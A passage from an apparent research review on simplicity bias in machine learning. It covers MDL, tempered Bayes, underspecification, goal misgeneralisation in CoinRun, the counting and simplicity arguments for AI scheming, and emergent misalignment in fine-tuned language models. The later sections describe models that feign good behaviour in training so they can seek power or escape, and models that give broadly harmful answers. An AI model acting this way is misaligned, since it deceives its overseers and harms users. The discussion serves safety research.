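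The task is to predict a yes/no label from an endless list of yes/no features. Each candidate classifier reports one feature. The first classifier is wrong on 20% of examples. Every other feature equals the label on "easy" examples, which are 40% of the total, and is an independent coin toss on the "hard" 60%. Each of the other classifiers is therefore wrong 30% of the time, so the first is the best.

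If about 600 of 1,000 training examples are hard, any particular bad classifier gets all the hard ones right with probability 2^(−600). But the number of bad classifiers is unlimited, and one of the first 2^600 or so will probably fit all the data by luck. Specifying that classifier takes about 600 bits in a code that describes the k-th classifier in roughly log₂ k bits.

| Classifier | Bits for the classifier | Bits for the labels | Total | Error on new examples |
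|---|---|---|---|---|
| The good one | Very few | 722 | About 722 | 20% |
| The lucky one | 600 | 0 | 600 | 30% |

The good classifier makes about 200 mistakes, and recording where they fall takes 722 bits, so MDL selects the lucky one. With 100,000 examples, the total is about 72,200 bits for the good classifier and 60,000 for the lucky one, so MDL still selects a lucky one. As data arrive, each lucky classifier soon makes a mistake, but another always replaces it.

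This failure is a kind of overfitting in which the learner accepts too long a description. It doesn't contradict the Occam bound, and choosing the classifier with the lowest bound would have avoided it. When the fit is imperfect, the bound penalises long descriptions much more heavily than MDL does. It permits an error of about 46% for the lucky classifier, while the good one's training error plus the allowance is about 26% with 1,000 examples. Grünwald and Langford prove that choosing by the lowest bound eventually leads to the best classifier.

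To turn a classifier into a code for labels, the method assumes that the classifier's mistakes are equally likely on every input, and this assumption about the noise fails. In a variant of the construction, the good classifier is always right on easy examples and wrong on a third of the hard ones, which again gives 20% overall. No classifier could do better on this source. A code that took into account where the mistakes occur would need only 0.92 bits for each hard label and nothing for the easy ones, or about 551 bits in total, compared with 600 for the lucky classifier. The standard code needs 722 bits because it treats the mistakes as equally likely across all 1,000 examples.

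How much this matters in practice is less clear. The result requires an infinite set of classifiers with infinite VC dimension and a code in which description lengths grow slowly along the list of classifiers. If they grow faster, the gap between the chosen classifier's error and the best classifier's error shrinks. Grünwald and Langford concede that people mostly apply this conversion to classifiers with continuous outputs, whereas theirs output only yes or no. Still, modellers very commonly assume that noise is the same for every input, and they rarely know how it depends on the input.

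### Giving the data less weight

A misspecified model can make evidence look far stronger than it is. Suppose someone considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% or 80% of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Each head in excess of the number of tails counts as two bits of evidence for the 80% hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses, 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails is an ordinary result for a fair coin, but it gives odds of 2^200 to 1 in favour of the 80% hypothesis, even though both hypotheses are equally wrong.

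The natural repair is to count each example for less. The repaired version of Bayes' rule raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate (no relation to an optimiser's step size):

new probability ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With a learning rate of η = 1, the update is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. In ridge regression, a learning rate of η gives exactly the same predictions as a penalty of λ = 1/η, measured relative to the original prior, so giving the data less weight penalises complexity more.

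*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) tested this on a seemingly harmless problem. Half the data points lie exactly at the origin. The rest have inputs spread between −1 and 1 and outcomes that are just noise around zero. The candidate models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, which include the correct prediction of zero everywhere. The only false assumption is that the noise is equally large at every input.

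In the experiments, standard Bayesian learning nevertheless overfitted, moving towards more and more complex models as the data grew. It worked very well when the researchers removed the points at the origin, so the overfitting came from points that lie exactly on the right answer. The researchers' explanation is that Bayesian prediction averages over many candidates, and here a mixture of bad candidates described the uneven noise better than any single candidate could. The mixture scored well in bits even though its predicted values were poor.

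With 100 points, a learning rate η of about 0.4 restored good predictions, but η is hard to choose. The obvious Bayesian method, picking the value with the highest marginal likelihood, fails because it gives a learning rate near 1. Grünwald and van Ommen instead go through the examples in order, compute the average loss on each for a single rule drawn at random from the current distribution, and choose the η with the smallest total. This removes the advantage of mixing the rules' predictions. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, also chose η well when scored by squared error but did terribly when scored in bits. A designer who tunes on held-out data from the right source can therefore still choose badly by measuring the wrong loss.

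If the model is in fact correct, lowering the learning rate η slows learning and leaves more uncertainty than necessary. At η = 0.4, for example, 100 examples count as only 40. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the true coefficients from the prior itself, their method usually chose a learning rate of a half or a quarter, and its predictions were only slightly worse than those of standard Bayes. When the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior assumed, their method did better than standard Bayes even with a correct model. The method also takes more computation, since it has to update after every example at every candidate value of η. Grünwald and van Ommen say that further study is needed to find out whether such failures occur in real-world data.

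Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews later ways of setting the learning rate, many of which aim to make the stated uncertainty match how much estimates would vary between repeated samples. A single learning rate can't in general achieve this for every parameter. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the learning rate also doesn't change which candidate the model settles on given enough data. This is the candidate closest to the source in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a few outliers can greatly change which one that is. Using a loss that is less sensitive to outliers changes which candidate the model settles on, but wastes some data if the original model was right. Jewson points out that more data weakens the effect of a bad prior but generally doesn't correct a misspecified model.

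These results complicate the advice to use a weaker penalty when the world is complex. In the ridge example, a real signal that the penalty had suppressed became more important in deployment, so a weaker penalty was better. In the polynomial experiment, the complexity was in the noise, and the remedy was a stronger penalty.

### Models that tie on held-out data

A penalty may also determine which model is learned when several perform equally well in the training environment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in deployment.

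One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, with one rate for infection and another for recovery. Early on, the growth rate of cases depends only on the difference between the two. An epidemic with an infection rate of 0.5 per day and a recovery rate of 0.25 has the same difference as one with rates of 0.35 and 0.1. Cases double about every 2.8 days in both, so the two can't be told apart using early data. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once in the first epidemic and 36% in the second.

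Both versions have two parameters and the same form. An L2 penalty on the rates would favour the second because its numbers are smaller, a difference that has nothing to do with the disease. A preference for simplicity always breaks a tie like this, but the choice is only as reliable as the reason for thinking that the simpler version is more likely to be correct in that case.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large networks. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The networks were nearly equally accurate on ordinary test images, but varied much more on images with blurring, pixelation and similar damage. In a medical example, models that graded photographs of the retina equally well differed on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The architecture, optimiser and explicit penalty were the same across models, so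 the preferences they create, even combined, didn't fully determine how a model would behave. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for the specific behaviour that deployment requires, rather than treating models as interchangeable because their held-out scores are similar.

### Agents trained in simulators

An agent acts repeatedly and learns from rewards, and its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Designers often train agents in simulators, which are cheaper and safer than the real world but also simpler. A policy can be adequate in the simulator only because the simulator leaves something out.

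Suppose a delivery robot has to stop at a line, and the floor in its training simulator always has the same grip. One policy stores a fixed braking distance, which takes 10 bits. Another touches the brakes, estimates the grip and calculates the distance, which takes 200 bits. Both stop at the line on every simulator run, so more runs would not favour the longer policy. With any penalty on description length, training that finds the optimum will therefore select the fixed distance. That policy fails on a wet floor, and tuning the penalty on new simulator runs would not have exposed the problem.

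Varying the simulator changes this calculation. Suppose the floors have different grips and the robot can recognise each floor by its colour. It could then store a table of colours and braking distances at 20 bits per floor. Beyond ten floors, the table is longer than the general rule. Adding training levels therefore makes memorising take more bits, but only if the levels differ in grip. If a thousand levels had different walls but the same grip, the fixed distance would still be the policy with the shortest description. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* makes the same argument for varied training environments, but about labels instead of actions.

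Agents can need many training levels to generalise to new ones. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of levels from CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, and tested them on new ones. The agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and the gap between training and test performance was still noticeable at 16,000. An L2 penalty, larger networks and random changes to the images each narrowed the gap. But the new levels came from the same generator, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can cope with something the generator never produces.

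A result in *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) seems to suggest the opposite. Limiting how many bits of information a policy could take from its observations made it more robust than ordinary policies and better at generalising to new tasks. The agent learns a model that predicts its next observation, and it is penalised only for using information that the model didn't predict. It can reduce this penalty by predicting better or by staying in situations that are easier to predict. A robot trained this way might take a wide corridor rather than a narrow ledge, where it would need constant precise corrections.

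The two results are compatible because they use different measures of simplicity. The braking example is about the number of bits needed to write the policy down, while Eysenbach and colleagues measure the number of bits the policy reads while acting. A policy that reads little is less exposed to missing or corrupted observations, and one that avoids delicate situations has some margin for error. But the robot with the fixed braking distance also reads very little, and if the grip of the floor changes, a limit on observed bits could discourage it from taking the measurement it needs. Limiting information is likely to help when deployment adds disturbances to a familiar world, but likely to hurt when it adds a new fact that the agent has to find out.

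A language-model agent trained with simulated tools can have the same problem. If the simulated search engine always returns correct pages and the simulated files never change while the agent is working, a policy that checks its results earns no more reward than one that doesn't. If the time or tokens used for checking also reduce the reward, training will tend to remove it. Adding tasks won't help unless some of them include tools that fail.

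### Signs that a deployed model is too simple

Higher error in deployment may only reflect noisier outcomes, so checking whether the errors are predictable is more informative. In the ridge example, the feature with the suppressed weight accounts for about 63% of the squared error in deployment, including the noise, but less than 2% on the training distribution. A second model, trained to predict the first one's errors from its inputs, would easily detect this feature's effect with a modest number of labelled deployment cases. If no such model predicts the errors better than chance on new cases, more noise is the likelier explanation, although the first model could also be missing structure that depends on something the inputs don't record.

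Over-shrinking shows up as outcomes that differ by more than the model predicts. If a predicted difference of 1 goes with an actual difference of 2 on average, the model's weights are too small for deployment, as in the earlier case where the true weight doubled. A ratio of actual to predicted differences below 1 suggests overfitting instead. The ratio is worth computing for separate features or groups as well as overall. In the example with 21 features, the overall ratio is only about 1.1, although the one suppressed feature has about a tenth of the weight it should.

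The most direct test is to retune the penalty using labelled examples from deployment. If a weaker penalty does clearly better with the same amount of training data, the old one was too strong for the model to learn structure that matters in deployment. If every strength does equally badly, the problem is probably one that changing the penalty can't fix, such as a missing input or a wrong assumption about the noise. More data from the old source won't fix it either.

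Some checks need no labels. The model comparison that Hooker and colleagues used to find cases for people to check also works with several models that tied on held-out data. Jewson describes a related check, sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the conclusions change when the model's assumptions are changed slightly. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, since they may all have left out the same thing, as in the ensembles of Shah and colleagues. Copies of the delivery robot would also agree with each other, because they would all brake at the same distance on a wet floor.

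## What a preference for simplicity implies about the goals a model learns

An agent's behaviour in training can fit several goals. If a coin always lies at the end of a corridor, an agent that goes to coins and an agent that goes to the ends of corridors earn the same reward, and more training in the same corridors won't distinguish them. Which agent training produces then depends on its inductive bias. If this bias favours simplicity, the learned goal may be a simpler substitute for the intended one. Some researchers argue that similar reasoning makes it plausible that advanced AI systems will behave well in training only as a means to some other end. Critics reply that the same argument would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalise.

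### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In a game where the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, an agent that skilfully avoids every enemy and then runs past the coin has learned the wrong goal, whereas running into an enemy is a failure of capability.

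The main experiment used CoinRun, the platform game from the study of overfitting agents described earlier. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, but in the test it was placed at random somewhere the agent could reach. The trained agents generally ignored the coin in the test and ran to the end of the level.

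An agent that ignores the coin will still often hit it by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. This small difference could have arisen because the trained agent got stuck or killed less often.

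Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Judging by the 2023 baseline, an agent that always ran right would have missed a little under half of the randomly placed coins, or about 1% of all the coins in training, so a small loss was enough to change what the agent learned.

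*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with training coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. The resulting agent also found coins in parts of the level where no coin had appeared during training. Many other policies would have fitted the training levels, such as searching only the last fifth. But a policy that goes to the coin wherever it is needs no condition about location, so it is probably simpler. The same preference for simplicity that favoured running right in the original levels may therefore have favoured the intended goal once the coin's position varied.

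### Simpler goals and goals that are easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why a substitute goal may be easier to learn than the intended one. The substitute may depend on features that are simpler or that suit the network's inductive bias, or the agent may achieve it more often and so get more frequent feedback during training. They didn't measure how simple any goal was, and their other experiments suggest that simplicity is only part of the explanation.

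In one experiment, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Slight variation was therefore much less effective here than in CoinRun.

In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then made the agent choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The choice more likely reflects which feature the network could extract more easily from the pixels than which goal was shorter, since "go to the yellow thing" isn't obviously shorter than "go to the diagonal line".

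A third game rewarded agents for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned to collect keys because they did this more often in training than they opened chests.

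An agent may also have more than one goal. Besides a policy, these agents had a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the policy's training. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers made the wall permeable to see whether the policy would stop there. The policy ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. It had therefore generalised differently from the critic, although the two had trained together on the same levels.

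To decide when behaviour counts as pursuing a goal at all, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. In one, the agent is trying to maximise some reward R. In the other, it follows a fixed policy d with no goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

η is a prior over rewards or policies. The agent counts as goal-directed if the first probability is higher. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the goal-directed explanation and 30 under the other, so it counted as pursuing the wrong goal. A path that got stuck had values of 72 and 69, so it counted as incompetence. The same method can infer which reward the agent is pursuing, but the answer depends partly on η(R), so inferring a goal from behaviour also requires a prior preference among goals.

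### The argument that simplicity favours scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a more worrying possibility, which he calls scheming. A schemer is a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. The modern form of the idea comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The argument that a preference for simplicity leads to scheming has roughly five premises:

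1. Training produces a model that pursues a long-term goal and understands that it is in training.
2. Performing well in training helps such a model to gain power later, which is useful for almost any long-term goal.
3. A very wide range of goals therefore leads to good behaviour in training, and some of these goals are simpler than the intended one.
4. Training favours simpler models.
5. The other costs of scheming are too small to cancel the advantage of a simpler goal.

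If all five hold, training is likely to produce a schemer. In CoinRun, running right earned reward only because of where the coin was, so varying the coin's position made that policy worse. But a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, because it would be trying to do whatever training rewards, so more varied training levels would not separate it from a model with the intended goal.

Hubinger has expressed the simplicity of a type of model in terms of how many models of that type there are. The more ways there are to be a schemer, the fewer bits it takes to specify some schemer or other in the space of possible models. The counting argument is related but doesn't involve bits. Its premise is that more goals are compatible with scheming than with being honestly well behaved, and its conclusion is that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

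Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its situation. Simplicity contributes little to this estimate. He thinks schemers' goals can probably be simpler in some sense, but points out that any such model has to represent concepts like honesty, human values and reward in detail. A schemer saves bits only in how it uses those concepts to direct its behaviour.

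Learning a simpler goal may shorten a model's description only slightly. If the model already represents a million concepts, 20 bits are enough to point to any one of them, so replacing a complicated goal concept with a simple one saves at most about 20 bits, which is tiny compared with the size of the model. But if a model's probability halves with each extra bit, saving 20 bits makes the simpler model about a million times more likely. How much the saving matters therefore depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions of this kind, which nobody has measured.

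Scheming also requires extra reasoning, because the model has to work out that performing well serves its distant goal and check for chances to escape. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. He also doubts the second premise, because training may keep changing a schemer's goal even while it performs well, so scheming might not protect it. And before a model understands that it is being trained, training penalises a schemer's goal whenever that goal leads to lower reward.

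### Counting functions and counting programs

Belrose and Pope (2024) make the best-known attack on these arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They construct a parallel argument that we should expect training to produce a network that overfits. A network that generalises has to give specific answers on new inputs, whereas one that overfits can give almost any answers, so there are far more ways to overfit.

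They apply this to a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data is 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008. Hardly any of these functions get even half of the other problems right, yet trained networks generalise to new problems. The image network trained on "poison" examples shows that networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why trained networks generalise.

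Belrose and Pope conclude that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Applied to the six faces of a die, it gives each face a one-in-six chance, but applied to every orientation the die could have, it wrongly predicts that the die will almost never land flat. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

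Hubinger replied that one should count programs, not functions. Suppose all programs are 1,000 bits long, and the computer ignores any bits after the working part. If an addition rule takes 200 bits, the other 800 can be anything, so 2^800 programs contain the rule. If a table of the training answers takes 600 bits, at most 2^400 programs contain the table, however they behave on other inputs. The addition rule is then at least 2^400 times more common. Counting programs therefore amounts to preferring short descriptions, and it predicts generalisation. So the failure of the overfitting argument doesn't refute a version of the scheming argument that counts programs.

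This seems a good answer to the parallel with overfitting, but it doesn't show that schemers are common. Hubinger said he would gladly count settings of a real network's weights, but that nobody understands them well enough to do so effectively. Belrose objected that we have no reason to expect conclusions about programs to hold for gradient descent. She also said that an argument based on the actual distribution of starting weights would no longer be a counting argument, though she allowed that this might be a matter of terminology.

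The remaining disagreement is about how much probability training gives to schemers as a group. Evidence about simple functions doesn't settle this. In the earlier experiments with large starting weights, random draws usually gave complex functions, even though any given simple function was far more likely than any given complex one. Many individually unlikely goals could similarly be more likely in total than one simple intended goal. Whether they are depends on how quickly the number of goals grows with complexity and how quickly the probability of each one falls. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) limits its general form of the argument to cases where there is no strong reason to expect the less numerous outcome. Such a reason exists for overfitting, but whether one exists for goals is disputed.

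### Does the preference apply to goals or to behaviour?

Belrose and Pope also object to treating a goal as a separate part of the model that training can fill with something simpler. They think a network learns many context-dependent habits, which people may then summarise as a goal, so it contains no short goal description for a simplicity preference to act on. They add that keeping a general planning system that could serve any goal would be wasteful, because training can usually do better by specialising the whole network for its task.

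Even an explicit internal objective may be a poor guide to behaviour. In Belrose and Pope's example, a hospital system asks a language model for many surgical plans, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system searched through more plans, they would expect it to find ones that exploit errors in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They wouldn't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, even though one might describe its goal as avoiding lawsuits.

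This objection is strongest for systems like the CoinRun agent, whose policy and critic didn't share a goal. It is weaker for a model that represents a distant aim and plans towards it, which is the kind of model Carlsmith's estimate assumes. Training on long tasks that require planning may make such a model more likely, even if it is less specialised.

Belrose and Pope say that "simplicity" is ambiguous in the argument for scheming. If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely models short codes, then calling schemers simple already assumes that they are likely. If it means whatever real networks prefer, they think the evidence counts against scheming. One reason is spectral bias, since a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when subtle cues indicate it could escape. However, a change that looks abrupt relative to the words the model reads could be gradual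 relative to some internal feature, such as the estimated chance of being caught. The experiments on spectral bias don't show which description matters for a large language model.

They also offer a simplicity argument for overfitting, in which a network fits the training data and returns a constant everywhere else. Although the constant is simple, the whole rule is complex because it has to identify the 992 training problems on which it adds correctly. This takes about 17,900 bits if the problems were chosen at random. A schemer needs no such list, because it applies the same strategy in training and afterwards. This parallel therefore weakens the argument for scheming less than the counting parallel does.

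### How to test the premises

The premise that training favours simpler goals is the easiest to test. Experimenters can build games in which two goals earn the same reward, then change the game so that the goals require different behaviour and see which one the agent pursues. It is harder to measure how simple each goal is without using that result. Experimenters could train agents on each goal alone, compare how much data they need, and predict which goal agents will learn when both earn the same reward, much as the coloured-digit experiment did for colour and shape. Langosco and colleagues leave open which substitute goals agents are most likely to learn.

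The permeable wall tested whether a system pursues one goal consistently. Similar tests could put any agent in situations where its possible goals require different actions. To test how much extra reasoning hurts performance, researchers could train some models to pursue a hidden goal and compare them with ordinary models under strict time limits. Carlsmith suggests that time pressure could increase this effect, as could making models rely on written reasoning that people can read.

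The hardest question to test is whether a capable model behaves well because it is scheming, since a schemer would also behave well on tests designed to reveal its motives. Researchers can more easily study whether training changes a model's behaviour broadly even when a narrower change would fit the data.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular aesthetic preferences.

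These experiments bear on simplicity because the training data do not determine how the model behaves on other topics. "Give bad answers" is a simpler rule than "give bad answers to medical questions only" in the sense that it needs no condition. But the original model already gives good answers on other topics, so the narrower rule changes fewer of its outputs. Which change is simpler depends on whether one measures the rule, the change in outputs or the change in weights.

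*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, which argues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. One can compare the two solutions by the size of the weight change each requires and by how well each tolerates noise in the weights. If the broad solution fits the training data with a smaller and more stable change, that is a good reason to expect gradient descent to reach it first. But this measures the simplicity of a change to one pretrained model, which may already contain features that make broad misbehaviour easy to produce. It doesn't show that a harmful goal is simpler than a harmless one. These models also misbehave openly, so the comparison isn't evidence that training favours a hidden goal over an honest one.

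Another approach changes the preference and keeps the data fixed. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* evaluates four regularisation methods during fine-tuning, including one based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It tests whether each method prevents broad misalignment while allowing narrow misalignment, and whether the model can still learn harmless tasks.

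Li and colleagues dispute that the misbehaviour spreads everywhere. They fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They asked the fine-tuned models 822 questions from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and chose questions that could have a harmful answer. For each question, they measured how far the original model's internal activations were from its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. Another language model rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were.

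Questions further from the fine-tuning data got less harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These figures use the layer with the strongest correlation and averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. In every dataset except insecure code, one of four, questions closer to the fine-tuning data were also more open-ended, which might explain part of the pattern.

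The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as requests for advice and as programming tasks, and the programming versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. They also looked for a shared "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity that earlier work had found to be similar in models trained on different datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. For medical advice and insecure code, it was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its misalignment worse.

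If fine-tuning had given each model a single unconditional goal of causing harm, we would expect distance and format to matter less. The results fit better with a preference for smooth functions, under which a change learned for some inputs spreads most strongly to similar ones. That would still be a simplicity bias, but it would apply to the model's behaviour across inputs rather than to a description of its goal. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

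Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, raise doubts about how robust the experiments are. They repeatedly fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad and good financial advice, and tested it by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. They reproduced emergent misalignment. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove it, and further training on bad advice didn't bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

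Rao and colleagues also tracked the direction in which the added fine-tuning weights changed. Earlier work had reported that this direction turned suddenly as misalignment appeared. They saw a turn in the first round of bad advice but not in later rounds, so it wasn't a reliable sign of misaligned behaviour. Most of their evidence comes from one model and one kind of advice. Still, if a difference in answer length can make a model look permanently realigned, it could also make one solution look simpler or more stable than another. Comparisons between broad and narrow misalignment therefore need training sets whose answers match in length and format.
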